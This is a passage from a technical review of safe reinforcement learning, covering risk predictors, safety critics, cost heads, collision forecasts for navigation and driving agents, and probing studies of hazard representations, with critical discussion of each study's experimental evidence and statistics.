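Labelling states as safe is harder than it looks, because an uneventful episode does not prove that its states could never lead to an accident. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid the problem by comparing dangerous examples with ordinary experience instead of with safe examples. Their classifier F receives a state and an action. It learns to tell whether the pair came from a collection of unsafe examples or from the agent's experience as a whole, which includes both safe and unsafe moments. If the collection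 is weighted by how common unsafe episodes are, Bayes' theorem gives the risk:

p(unsafe | s, a) = F(s, a) / (1 − F(s, a))

An output of 1/3 therefore means a risk of 50 per cent, and an output of 1/2 means a risk of 100 per cent. Zhang and Guo restrict F to the range from 0 to 1/2 so that the risk cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Zhang and Guo use the predicted risk p to change the reward at each step to r − λ·p and to end a training episode as soon as p exceeds 0.9. They also derive a minimum λ intended to make every unsafe episode worth less than any safe one of the same length, assuming that risk rises steadily until the accident. For an accident after 100 steps, with an initial risk of zero, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards that vary by at most 1, their formula requires λ to exceed about 18. The minimum is this high because they count the penalty only in the last ten steps, once the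 risk has passed 0.9.

The experiments used four simulated walking or running robots, three seeds and a million training steps. A violation meant the robot fell or, for the humanoid, its head fell to the ground. The method earned far more reward for a given number of violations than two agents that used other reward penalties or a Lagrangian method. It roughly matched SMBPO, which learns a model of the environment's dynamics, doing slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two.

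These counts may overstate the method's benefit. When training stops an episode just before a likely fall, that fall is not counted, even if the policy has not learned to prevent it. A deployed robot would need another way to avoid falling. Zhang and Guo did not test the reward penalty without early stopping, so it is unclear how much safer the policy itself became.

### Safety critics that reject actions

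A filter acts more directly than a penalty, because it can stop the agent from taking an action that its policy still prefers. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic to estimate the discounted chance of failure after an action:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

I(s) is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. The filter removes every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε, and the agent samples from the rest. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

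Because of the discount, ε does not strictly limit the probability of failure. With γ_safe = 0.9, an action that is certain to cause a failure 30 steps later has an estimate of about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 allows it. A larger γ_safe would exclude the action but make the critic harder to train.

The agent first learned an easier version of each task in a setting where failures were acceptable. It then learned a harder version with the filter on. The comparison agent went through the same two stages using SAC, the underlying algorithm, without a safety critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the filtered agent fell in about 1 per cent of episodes. In a task where a four-legged robot learned to run faster, the filtered agent fell about 5 per cent of the time and the comparison agent about three times as often. The filtered agent also learned faster and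 more steadily on that task, probably because fewer episodes ended early.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested an agent that used the same critic's estimates as a penalty in its objective. It learned the lava task well, but only the filtered agent was safe while learning. This favours filtering over penalising, although the filtered agent's objective also included a safety term.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately trained the critic to overestimate danger. They added a term to its loss that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored experience. Unfamiliar actions therefore receive higher risk estimates. At each step the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes one with a low enough estimate, or the one with the lowest estimate if none qualifies.

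Their threshold tightens after a bad round of training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − average failures per episode in the last round)

where χ is the failure rate that the designer will accept. If χ is 0.03, γ is 0.99 and 1 per cent of the last episodes failed, ε is 0.0002. If more than 3 per cent failed, ε becomes negative. No action with an estimate of zero or more can then pass, and the agent takes the least risky action every time.

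Across simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with four seeds, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe methods and earned similar or higher rewards. It also had fewer failures than an agent that simply lost 10 points of reward for each failure. Predicting danger appears to have helped more than punishing failures. However, Bharadhwaj and colleagues also used the critic to constrain the policy's updates, so the filter alone does not account for the improvement.

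In these studies, a single risk estimate was useful as a filter, although it did not help Mani and colleagues' agents as an extra input. A filter already specifies what to do when the estimate is high, whereas an agent that receives the estimate as an input must learn how to respond.

### The cost of caution

A safety critic can overestimate danger when it learns from an early policy that fails more often than the current one. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that even a careful step can look dangerous if the early policy fell soon afterwards. They reduce the problem by training the critic on recent episodes collected with the filter on, in which dangerous actions rarely follow safe ones.

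The filtered agent was still somewhat too cautious. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, it dropped the cube less often than any other agent but performed worse than the unfiltered one. In the lava task, the agent took the long way round both pits when the threshold ε was 0.05, but crossed the bridge despite the noise in its movements when ε was 0.2. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that a stricter limit reduced failures in every environment but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, quite a few failures occurred early in training because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous.

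Replacing risky actions can leave a robot moving back and forth without reaching its target. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a safety critic and a recovery policy before the main task began. The recovery policy took over when the critic's risk estimate for the main policy's action was too high. If an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the main policy drove the robot forward and the recovery policy drove it back, so it could shuttle indefinitely at the edge of the danger zone. This happened even with fully trained policies.

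Wang and colleagues dealt with this by giving the main policy extra reward for choosing actions close to the recovery policy's in risky states. The robot then learned to avoid the conflict and violated its safety constraint significantly less often. Their critic may have made the conflict more likely, because it learned the risk of each action from an agent that otherwise moved at random. Srinivasan and colleagues' argument implies that such a critic would overestimate the danger to a competent driver.

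### A-Lag: a cost head behind a stop-gradient

A more recent experiment bears more directly on what a shared encoder contains. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to adapt to an unfamiliar task without changing their weights. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its input is a record of its attempts so far, including the rewards and costs, plus a reward target and the remaining cost budget.

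Their base method, Safe AD, trains the transformer to imitate a teacher. The teacher searches for a hidden goal or speed limit while its budget allows, then uses what it has found. Kwon and colleagues add a cost head that predicts the immediate cost of an action from the transformer's features u:

L_cost = average of ( ĉ(sg(u), a) − c/c₀ )²

Here ĉ is the prediction, c the actual cost, c₀ a scaling constant and sg the stop-gradient. The head is a single linear layer. Gradients from its loss do not reach the transformer, which learns only by imitation, as in Safe AD.

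The extended method, A-Lag, uses the predictions to change the probability of each action:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

Suppose the transformer gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the head predicts costs of 1.0 and 0.2. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.7·e⁻² ≈ 0.095 and 0.3·e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.201. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.32 and 0.68. The expected predicted cost falls from 0.76 to about 0.46. If both actions had the same predicted cost, the probabilities would not change for any λ.

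The agent starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it after each episode, up to a fixed maximum, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier during training. In the grid world, when the budget is 5, an episode with a cost of 8 raises λ by 0.2.

Kwon and colleagues ran experiments in five environments with three training seeds: DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles; two navigation tasks in which the robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it reaches them; and two running robots with a hidden speed limit. A-Lag with λ fixed at zero does not use the cost head, so comparing it with the full method isolates the effect of the predictions.

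| Environment | Cost: Safe AD | Cost: A-Lag, λ = 0 | Cost: A-Lag | Final return: Safe AD | Final return: A-Lag, λ = 0 | Final return: A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 0.489 | 0.506 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 206.7 | 220.9 | 218.5 |
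| Ant | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 350.9 | 289.0 | 286.4 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments, and a lower mean final return in all but HalfCheetah. The cost differences in PointGoal and HalfCheetah are small enough to depend on which test tasks the researchers drew. A-Lag's cost advantage also depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of histories from a stronger teacher, A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and share.

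With the same weights, turning on the multiplier reduced the cost by 17 per cent in CarGoal and by 5 to 8 per cent in DarkRoom, PointGoal and HalfCheetah. In Ant it raised the cost by 15 per cent, so the cost predictions cannot explain A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD there. With the multiplier, the Ant agent went over its budget slightly less often, but when it did, it exceeded the budget by about 12 on average instead of 7.

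### Why predicted and actual cost can part ways

Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost. For a fixed history, it falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted costs across the agent's possible actions:

d/dλ E[ĉ] = −Var(ĉ) ≤ 0

The result concerns a single choice. It doesn't guarantee a lower actual cost, because the head may be wrong, particularly about actions the teacher seldom took. Even perfect predictions would not guarantee this, since they cover only the next step and changing the action also changes what happens later.

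To see this in the two-action example, suppose one action has an immediate cost of 0.2 and always leads to a later cost of 1.5, while the other has an immediate cost of 1.0 and no later cost. Before the adjustment, the expected total cost is 0.7·1.0 + 0.3·1.7 = 1.21. With λ = 2 it rises to about 1.48, although the expected immediate cost falls, as proved. A safety critic would count the later cost, at least in part. Something similar may have happened in Ant, but Kwon and colleagues do not establish the cause. When they tried fixed values of λ on the training tasks, larger values sometimes led to more budget violations in the two navigation environments.

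### Usable information without hazard training

The predictions lowered the actual cost in four environments even though the stop-gradient kept the prediction loss from changing the transformer's features, so those features must already have contained usable information about immediate costs. This is to be expected, because the transformer receives past costs and the remaining budget as inputs, and imitating a teacher that avoids costly places requires some knowledge of where those places are. An encoder trained only to earn reward might give a cost head much less of this information.

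These results do not show whether training on costs would have changed the features. To find out, one could remove the stop-gradient but keep λ at zero, so that the cost head could affect behaviour only by training the transformer. This test would need many seeds, because Safe AD and A-Lag with λ = 0 train their policies on the same loss, yet their mean costs in Ant differ by 36 per cent. With three seeds, chance variation between training runs could be mistaken for a large safety improvement from the auxiliary loss.

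## Tests in unseen rooms, on recorded traffic and with noisy sensors

Most agents described so far faced the same kinds of hazard in testing as in training. Harder tests put the agent in unseen rooms or in traffic recorded elsewhere, or make its sensors unreliable. Collision prediction brought modest gains in unseen rooms. On recorded traffic, steps-to-cost forecasts reduced cost more often than they raised it, but they raised the success rate only slightly more often than they lowered it.

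### A collision head in unseen rooms

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Target-Driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes via Generative Imitation Learning*, trained a robot to find a place shown in a target image. The robot learned by imitating shortest paths, not from reward. A separate head predicts whether each available action would cause a collision. This is still an auxiliary task in the strict sense, because the head shares an image encoder with the policy but the policy never receives its predictions.

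Wu and colleagues tested the robot on 1,000 tasks of at most 100 steps each, in scenes outside the training set. With the collision head, it averaged 48.1 collisions per task and reached 28.7 per cent of its targets. Without the head, it averaged 56.2 collisions and reached 27.1 per cent. Removing either of two other parts of the system raised collisions less, to 50.1 and 51.3, but lowered the success rate much more. The collision head therefore seems to have reduced collisions in particular, rather than improving performance in general.

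The 14 per cent reduction is encouraging, but the published table does not show how much the results varied between training runs. The better robot still collided almost once for every two steps it was allowed. Many of these collisions were probably repeated attempts to push through the same obstacle, because a robot that hits something can stay there until its time runs out.

### Training the predictor first

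Lian and Zhang (2025) used reinforcement learning and a separate predictor in *Improving Collision-Free Success Rate For Object Goal Visual Navigation Via Two-Stage Training*. Their agents search for objects in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 realistic kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The agent sees one colour image at a time, without depth information, and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn, tilt the camera or declare that it has finished. An episode counts as a collision-free success if the agent finishes without hitting anything, with the object in view and no more than 1.5 metres away.

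In the first stage, which lasts a million episodes, the agent explores without a penalty for collisions. The predictor learns from the agent's forward moves, each labelled with whether it caused a collision. Its own recurrent layers let it use earlier images as well as the current one. The policy receives a zero in place of the forecast, so the predictor's early mistakes cannot affect it.

In the second stage, which lasts two million episodes, each collision reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 points. Lian and Zhang freeze the predictor and feed its output to the policy. The prediction loss never trains the policy's weights, so the prediction is an extra input, like SRPL's forecast, rather than an auxiliary task.

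They tested the method on six existing navigation models, one of them in two setups, always training in 80 rooms and testing in 20 or 40 others. The rate of collision-free success rose in all seven cases, by 2 to 9 percentage points. For one model, L-sTDE, they also compared the method with others and tested it with parts removed. The results below come from the 20 test rooms, with standard deviations over five trials.

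| Version | Collision penalty | Collision predictor | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | none | none | 60.0 ± 0.4% |
| Penalty alone | 0.1 throughout | none | 61.2 ± 2.3% |
| Penalty and reward for progress | 0.1 throughout | none | 61.5 ± 1.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | none mentioned | shares the policy's image encoder | 61.6 ± 1.7% |
| Prediction alone | none | output fed to policy, never frozen | 60.2 ± 1.3% |
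| Two stages without predictor | 0.5 in second stage | none | 63.3 ± 0.5% |
| Full two-stage method | 0.5 in second stage | trained first, then frozen and fed to policy | 65.3 ± 0.6% |

The full method beat the shared-encoder version by 3.7 points, but this doesn't show that an extra input works better than an auxiliary loss, because the agents also had different penalties. The two-stage agent without a predictor reached 63.3 per cent, so 3.3 of the full method's 5.3-point gain came from adding a penalty of 0.5 after the agent had learned to find objects. It is unclear how much of that was due to the delay and how much to the larger penalty, because the agent penalised from the start lost only 0.1 per collision.

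The predictor added the remaining 2.0 points. If the five trials were separate training runs, this gain is nearly six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, although all the runs used the same 20 test rooms. The shared-encoder version gained 1.6 points over the unmodified model, or about two standard errors. Giving that version the same two stages and penalty would have allowed a fair comparison of the two ways of using a collision prediction.

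Lian and Zhang report collision-free success, but neither the number of collisions nor how often agents found the object with or without collisions, so part of the gain could come from better searching. Collision-free success also doesn't distinguish one collision from fifty, so a reduction from 56 collisions to 48, as in Wu and colleagues' own test, might not change it.

### Why a predictor can get worse as its agent improves

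In the training rooms, the agent with prediction alone reached a collision-free success rate above 80 per cent, the highest of any version. In unseen rooms it reached only 60.2 per cent, about the same as the unmodified model.

An agent trained without a collision penalty still learned to avoid collisions. In this simulator, a forward move that hits a table leaves the agent where it was, and most of the models lose a little reward for every step they take. A collision therefore wastes a step and, for most of the models, slightly reduces the total reward.

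Lian and Zhang suggest two reasons for the drop in unseen rooms. First, the predictor kept learning while its data became less useful. As the agent improved, it explored less and repeated the same successful routes, so the predictor trained on fewer collisions and fewer kinds of place. Second, the policy came to depend on forecasts that were almost perfect in the training rooms but worse elsewhere. Because its reward included no penalty, little else in training taught it about obstacles.

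Rare collisions can distort a predictor. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the paper, that 10 per cent of forward moves cause a collision early in training and 1 per cent do so later. Then 100,000 moves provide 10,000 examples of collisions early on but only 1,000 later. If a certain view of a chair is nine times as common before collisions as before clear moves, a predictor fitted to the early data should give that view a 50 per cent chance of collision, while one fitted to the later data should give it about 8 per cent. The later forecast would be far too low in an unfamiliar room if the agent collided there as often as it did early in training.

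Earlier methods, such as Lipton and colleagues' fear model, handle the problem by keeping old experience. Freezing the predictor is simpler, and it suits this task because the label concerns only the next move. Whether a 25-centimetre step hits the table doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Freezing a predictor of the number of steps until the next crash would be riskier, because its predictions would still reflect the crash-prone policy that produced its labels.

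Lian and Zhang's explanation is plausible but untested. They do not report the predictor's accuracy in either set of rooms, and the full method differed from the prediction-only agent in using a penalty as well as in freezing its predictor. Freezing also did not remove the gap between familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The full method reached around 80 per cent in training and, like the prediction-only agent, did worse in the test rooms, losing about 15 points.

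### Measuring the obstacle directly

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They used buildings absent from training and recorded every forward move that the edge of the walkable area cut short. The simulator usually lets an agent slide along a wall after touching it. Under that rule, between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of successful episodes included contact. When Pham and colleagues stopped the agents from sliding, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. An agent can therefore look competent in unfamiliar rooms only because the simulator lets it slide along walls.

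They then tested which signals predicted a collision within the next three moves. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a moment before a collision gets a higher risk score than a moment with no collision ahead. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Signals from the policy's output, such as its uncertainty about which action to take, scored from 0.30 to 0.67. The clearance calculated from a depth image scored from 0.76 to 0.83. A record of places where the agent had already become stuck scored from 0.86 to 0.98, but it can't predict the first collision at a new spot.

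Pham and colleagues combined the last two signals in a guard that blocks a risky forward step, turns the agent towards open space and returns control to the unchanged policy. With sliding off, the guard raised the success rate of one agent, ETP-R1, from 50.5 to 57.4 per cent. Its collision-free success rate rose from 29.1 to 39.2 per cent. The record of stuck positions on its own produced nearly all of the gain in overall success, and the depth check produced all of the gain in collision-free success.

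These figures are a useful baseline for learned predictors. The guard needed no training on collisions, so it did not depend on rare labels and could not overfit to training rooms. It could still be improved considerably, since a version that knew exactly where the agent could walk reached 61.3 per cent collision-free success. Some boundaries have no visible surface in the depth image, and the guard detected these only after the agent ran into them. Lian and Zhang's agents had no depth camera, so they could not have used the same check without first estimating distances from colour images.

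### Forecasts on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya moved SRPL, which gives the policy a steps-to-cost forecast, from artificial tasks to recorded traffic. A different group developed SRPL, so their study is also an independent test. They took 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each of two datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes with other vehicles that could react to the agent's car. The agent received lidar-like distance readings, the state of its own car and ten points along its route. Crashing and leaving the road each incurred a cost of 2.

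Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five safe reinforcement-learning algorithms with and without the forecast, for 3.84 million steps and four random seeds each. Mani and colleagues had used three of them: CPO, TRPO-PID and a version of CRPO. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O, both penalise the policy for cost. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested every agent on the dataset it had trained on and, without further training, on the other one. The tables give the average without the forecast and then with it. The bottom rows are averages over the five algorithms, calculated from the published figures.

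| Mean cost | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on nuPlan | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 2.12 → 2.63 | 2.13 → 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 3.49 → 1.45 | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 2.95 → 5.43 | 9.70 → 3.25 |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 7.61 → 3.81 | 2.50 → 4.56 |
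| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 2.22 → 2.68 | 3.23 → 1.79 |
| Average | 1.95 → 1.43 | 2.42 → 2.78 | 3.68 → 3.20 | 4.08 → 2.41 |

| Success rate | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on nuPlan | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 79% → 78% | 76% → 72% | 79% → 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 72% → 66% | 75% → 60% | 65% → 49% |
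| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 52% → 71% | 42% → 69% | 56% → 65% |
| CRPO | 82% → 83% | 92% → 74% | 90% → 71% | 75% → 77% |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 78% → 85% | 74% → 92% | 75% → 56% |
| Average | 81% → 88% | 75% → 75% | 71% → 73% | 70% → 66% |

Cost fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons and success rose in 11. Both measures improved in only six, three of them in the Waymo test with Waymo-trained agents. Both got worse in two, including CRPO on nuPlan, where cost more than doubled and success fell by 18 points. In the other 12, one measure improved and the other got worse.

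The direction of that trade-off depended on the algorithm. With PPO-Lagrangian, the forecast reduced cost in all four tests but also reduced success in three. With TRPO-PID, it raised success in all four but also raised cost in three. On nuPlan, for example, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 52 to 71 per cent, while its cost rose from 2.49 to 5.17. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast when low cost is the priority.

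CPO had gained most from the forecast in Mani and colleagues' experiments, but on recorded traffic its success rate fell in three of the four tests. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's limits on policy updates, combined with the forecast, make the agent too cautious in complex traffic. That explanation fits the two tests with familiar traffic, where cost also fell, but not the test of agents trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, where cost rose.

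Even the lowest-cost agents in the table had much higher average costs than replays of the recorded drives. The agents averaged 1.15 on Waymo and 0.86 on nuPlan, while the replays averaged 0.16 and 0.07.

### Whether the forecast helped agents adapt

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that SRPL improved generalisation to the other dataset in several cases. But an agent can do better on that dataset simply because it performs better in general. A stricter test is whether the forecast reduces the drop in performance caused by training on one dataset and testing on the other.

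On Waymo scenes, agents trained on nuPlan had an average cost 1.73 higher than those trained on Waymo when neither group used the forecast. The forecast did not reduce this gap, which was 1.77 when both groups used it. On nuPlan scenes, agents trained on Waymo had an average cost 1.66 higher than those trained on nuPlan without the forecast, and slightly lower with it. Most of that improvement came from TRPO-PID, whose cost without the forecast was exceptionally high after transfer. Among the other algorithms, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

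With the forecast, all five algorithms left the road less often on nuPlan when they had trained on Waymo than when they had trained on nuPlan itself, which is another consistent sign of useful transfer. Without the forecast, this was true of three. But the agents that used the forecast also reached their destinations less often after training on Waymo (66 per cent on average) than after training on nuPlan (75 per cent).

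Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the better transfer from Waymo to its variety. Its scenes contain about 85 vehicles on average, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and have longer routes and more intersections. The explanation is reasonable, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and comparing only these two cannot isolate the effect of variety.

### What the significance tests measured

For each algorithm and test, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the agents with and without the forecast on the same 1,000 scenes. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences between paired results were consistently in one direction, and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.05.

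The test can show that one set of trained agents drives differently from another, but not that training again with the forecast would produce the same advantage. For that question, the sample size is the number of training runs, which was four. Kwon and colleagues' results for the Ant robot suggest that chance differences between runs can be large. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not explain how the 1,000 pairs account for the four seeds.

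Of the 16 significant changes in success rate, eight were increases and eight were decreases. This split would be expected if retraining an agent simply made it better in some cases and worse in others, although it could also mean that the forecast helps some algorithms and harms others. The evidence on cost is stronger, with 11 significant decreases and two increases. But these 13 results come from only ten pairs of training conditions, each tested twice, so they are not independent.

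The lack of a correction for multiple comparisons matters less. If nothing had changed, about two of the 40 tests would be significant by chance, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya found 29. Correcting for the number of tests would remove some weak results, but the samples would still be scenes rather than training runs.

The reported effect sizes also look too large. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define the effect size as r = |z|/√n, where z is the test statistic and n the sample size, and they call anything above 0.5 large. For PPO-Lagrangian on Waymo, where success rose from 81 to 90 per cent, they report r = 0.85. If each of the 1,000 scenes gives one pass or fail per agent, r is greatest when 90 scenes change from fail to pass and none change back. Then z is √90, or about 9.5, and r is 9.5/√1000, or 0.30. Averaging each scene over four seeds would raise the maximum only to about 0.6.

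An r of 0.85 would be possible if n counted only the scenes whose outcome changed. In that case, r measures how one-sided the changes were and is a poor measure of how much better the agent drove. The rise of nine percentage points is easier to interpret and does not depend on how n was counted.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya posted a revised version of the paper on 23 December 2025, four days after the first. By October 2026, no one appears to have published a later version or an independent repetition of the driving experiments, so the results still come only from those four seeds.

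### Noisy lidar

In the driving study, Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the lidar readings of agents trained on Waymo, then tested them on 500 scenes at each noise level. They report that without the forecast, CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even with fairly little noise, while with the forecast it stayed below 3 at every level tested. The other algorithms also generally had higher rewards and lower costs with the forecast when the noise was low or moderate.

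The noise was severe compared with a real lidar's. The readings run from 0 to 1 over a range of 50 metres, so a noise level of 0.1 means a typical error of 5 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane. The noise was also Gaussian, whereas rain or fog can distort readings in more structured ways. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they did not test realistic sensor faults.

To explain the result, they proposed that the forecast steadies the policy's actions. They compared CPO's steering and acceleration outputs with and without noise on 100 observations. They reported that the forecast reduced the variance by 3.5 percentage points at a noise level of 0.01 and by 79.7 points at 0.1. They did not repeat this analysis for the other four algorithms.

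The figures support the claim that outputs were steadier at the higher noise level, but they do not establish why the agent drove better. At 0.01 the forecast hardly changed the variance, so steadier outputs could not explain a large difference in cost there. Steadiness is also not always desirable, since a policy that ignored its lidar would produce perfectly stable actions under lidar noise but would hit the car in front.

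It isn't obvious why the forecast should be steady, since the predictor computes it from the same lidar readings that the policy receives. Some errors may cancel out when the predictor combines many readings into a few probabilities. Alternatively, training with the forecast may have made the policy rely less on individual readings. Adding noise to the predictor's input but not the policy's, and then the reverse, would help separate these explanations. Replacing the forecast with a constant would show whether the trained agent uses it when the lidar is noisy.

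## Measurements of what trained networks encode about hazards

Accident counts and rewards reveal little about what a network has learned, so some researchers examine its features directly. They have found that agents can learn to encode information about collisions and obstacles from the main task alone, without a hazard-prediction task. In one game, disabling a hazard feature made the agent crash far more often. A limited search found no study that compares the features of otherwise identical agents trained with and without hazard prediction, and so no direct evidence of what the hazard task adds.

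### How a probe works

To probe a network, researchers freeze it, run it through many episodes, and store its features at each step with a label, such as whether a collision follows within three steps. They train a simple classifier on some episodes and test it on the rest. A linear probe gives each possible label k the score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of features and w_k is a list of learned weights. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer. Because a linear probe can only add up weighted features, it has little capacity to work out the answer for itself.

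The test episodes should come from rooms or levels that the probe did not train on. Neighbouring steps look almost identical, so if researchers split the data step by step, the probe could score well just by recognising places.

A high probe score means little without controls. A probe may also do well on an untrained encoder, because random weights often preserve much of the input. A probe trained on the raw observation shows how easy the label is to predict without an encoder. Shuffling the labels should reduce the score to chance, and if it doesn't, the test is flawed.

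These three controls can show that training put information into the features, but not which part of the training did so. Isolating the hazard task's contribution requires a comparison with an encoder trained without it. Suppose a probe for upcoming collisions has an AUROC of 0.90 on an encoder trained with hazard prediction and 0.62 on an untrained one. If the probe scores 0.88 on an encoder trained on reward alone, the hazard task has added almost nothing that the probe can detect.

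Each encoder should also process the same recorded episodes. If each agent supplied its own episodes, the safer agent's would contain fewer examples of danger, and the two probes would be tested on different data.

### Collisions in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated houses without a camera or a collision sensor. Each agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It was rewarded for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, with a tiny penalty for each step. There was no auxiliary task. The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar houses.

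The agent's memory is a recurrent network with a state of 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on a million of these states to detect whether the move just made had caused a collision. The probe was 98 per cent accurate on held-out data. They then retrained it with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Those ten units alone gave 96 per cent accuracy. Their activity fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for clear forward moves and two for turns.

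This is good evidence that a network can hold information about collisions without being trained to predict them, but weaker evidence that it learned to extract that information. A forward move that changes the agent's position by much less than 25 centimetres must have hit something, and the network receives both its position and its previous action as inputs, so even an untrained network might retain some information about collisions. Wijmans and colleagues did use an untrained control in another test, in which a decoder reconstructed a floor plan from the agent's memory. The reconstructed plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5 per cent on average for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. They do not report this control for collisions, and instead compare the probe's 98 per cent with 50 per cent for random guessing, which is too low a baseline if clear moves were more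 common than collisions.

The probe also detects collisions that have already happened, which is not the same as predicting them. In a separate test, decoders estimated the agent's future position. Ten steps ahead, they did better than decoders given the memory of a different episode, but much further ahead they did no better, and by one measure worse. They made large errors when the agent had to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues consider this unsurprising because an agent that could foresee a dead end would not have entered it.

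The same problem affects any probe for future hazards. If an agent avoids the collisions that its features predict, most of the collisions left in its episodes will be ones that its features failed to predict. A probe trained and tested on those episodes would underestimate how much the encoder represents about hazards. Recording episodes under a different policy, or forcing the agent into risky positions, would reduce this bias.

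Some of the agents' behaviour suggests that they used the collision information. They spent most of each episode near a wall, as if feeling their way along it, and agents without memory almost never reached the goal. When Wijmans and colleagues gave a second agent the first agent's final memory, it took shorter routes between the same points. These results show that the memory as a whole was useful. The researchers do not report disabling the ten collision units to see whether the agent still followed walls, which would be necessary to find out whether those units mattered.

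### Sighted agents and untrained networks

An agent that can see may have less need to remember collisions. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) examined agents in AI2-THOR that used a camera to search for objects or reach given coordinates. Capable agents collide too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers fed every network the same recorded routes, which a person had driven with deliberate collisions and detours. They probed the networks with sets of decision trees, which can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

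Probes could not predict collisions well from the features of any of four object-search networks, two trained and two untrained. One trained network did contain information about obstacles. A probe of its features achieved an AUROC of 0.75 when predicting whether the spot just ahead was reachable, much better than probes of the other three. The agent with that network found its object in 46 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for the other trained agent.

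For the agents that moved to given coordinates, the probe could also predict from the untrained networks which nearby spots were reachable. This was partly because of the position sensor, since a place the agent has just left must be reachable, and partly because of the image encoder, which in one version had learned to classify photographs before navigation training. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the position readings with noise, navigation training still did not improve the probe's score for that version. Without the untrained networks for comparison, they could easily have attributed the information to navigation training.

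The contrast with the blind agents is plausible, because a blind agent can find a wall only by hitting it, while a sighted agent can look again. But the two studies also differ in their probes, routes and number of training examples (a million in one and 28,000 in the other).

Whether the trained or untrained network does better can also depend on the score used. Wijmans and colleagues tried to reconstruct floor plans from the memory of agents with a depth camera. The untrained network scored slightly higher on overlap with the true plan (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), but the trained network scored higher on an accuracy measure that gave open and blocked space equal weight (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). The researchers judged the test inconclusive.

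### Risk in the policy's output

A policy's outputs are a poor substitute for its features, though they are easier to examine. The output signals that Pham and colleagues tested were weak predictors of collisions. For the agent called CMA, the probability of stopping had an AUROC of 0.301, which means that it was usually lower just before a collision than at other times. An AUROC this far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the signal would give 0.699. But the direction and strength of the signals varied between agents, so a safety system that relied on them would need separate calibration for each agent.

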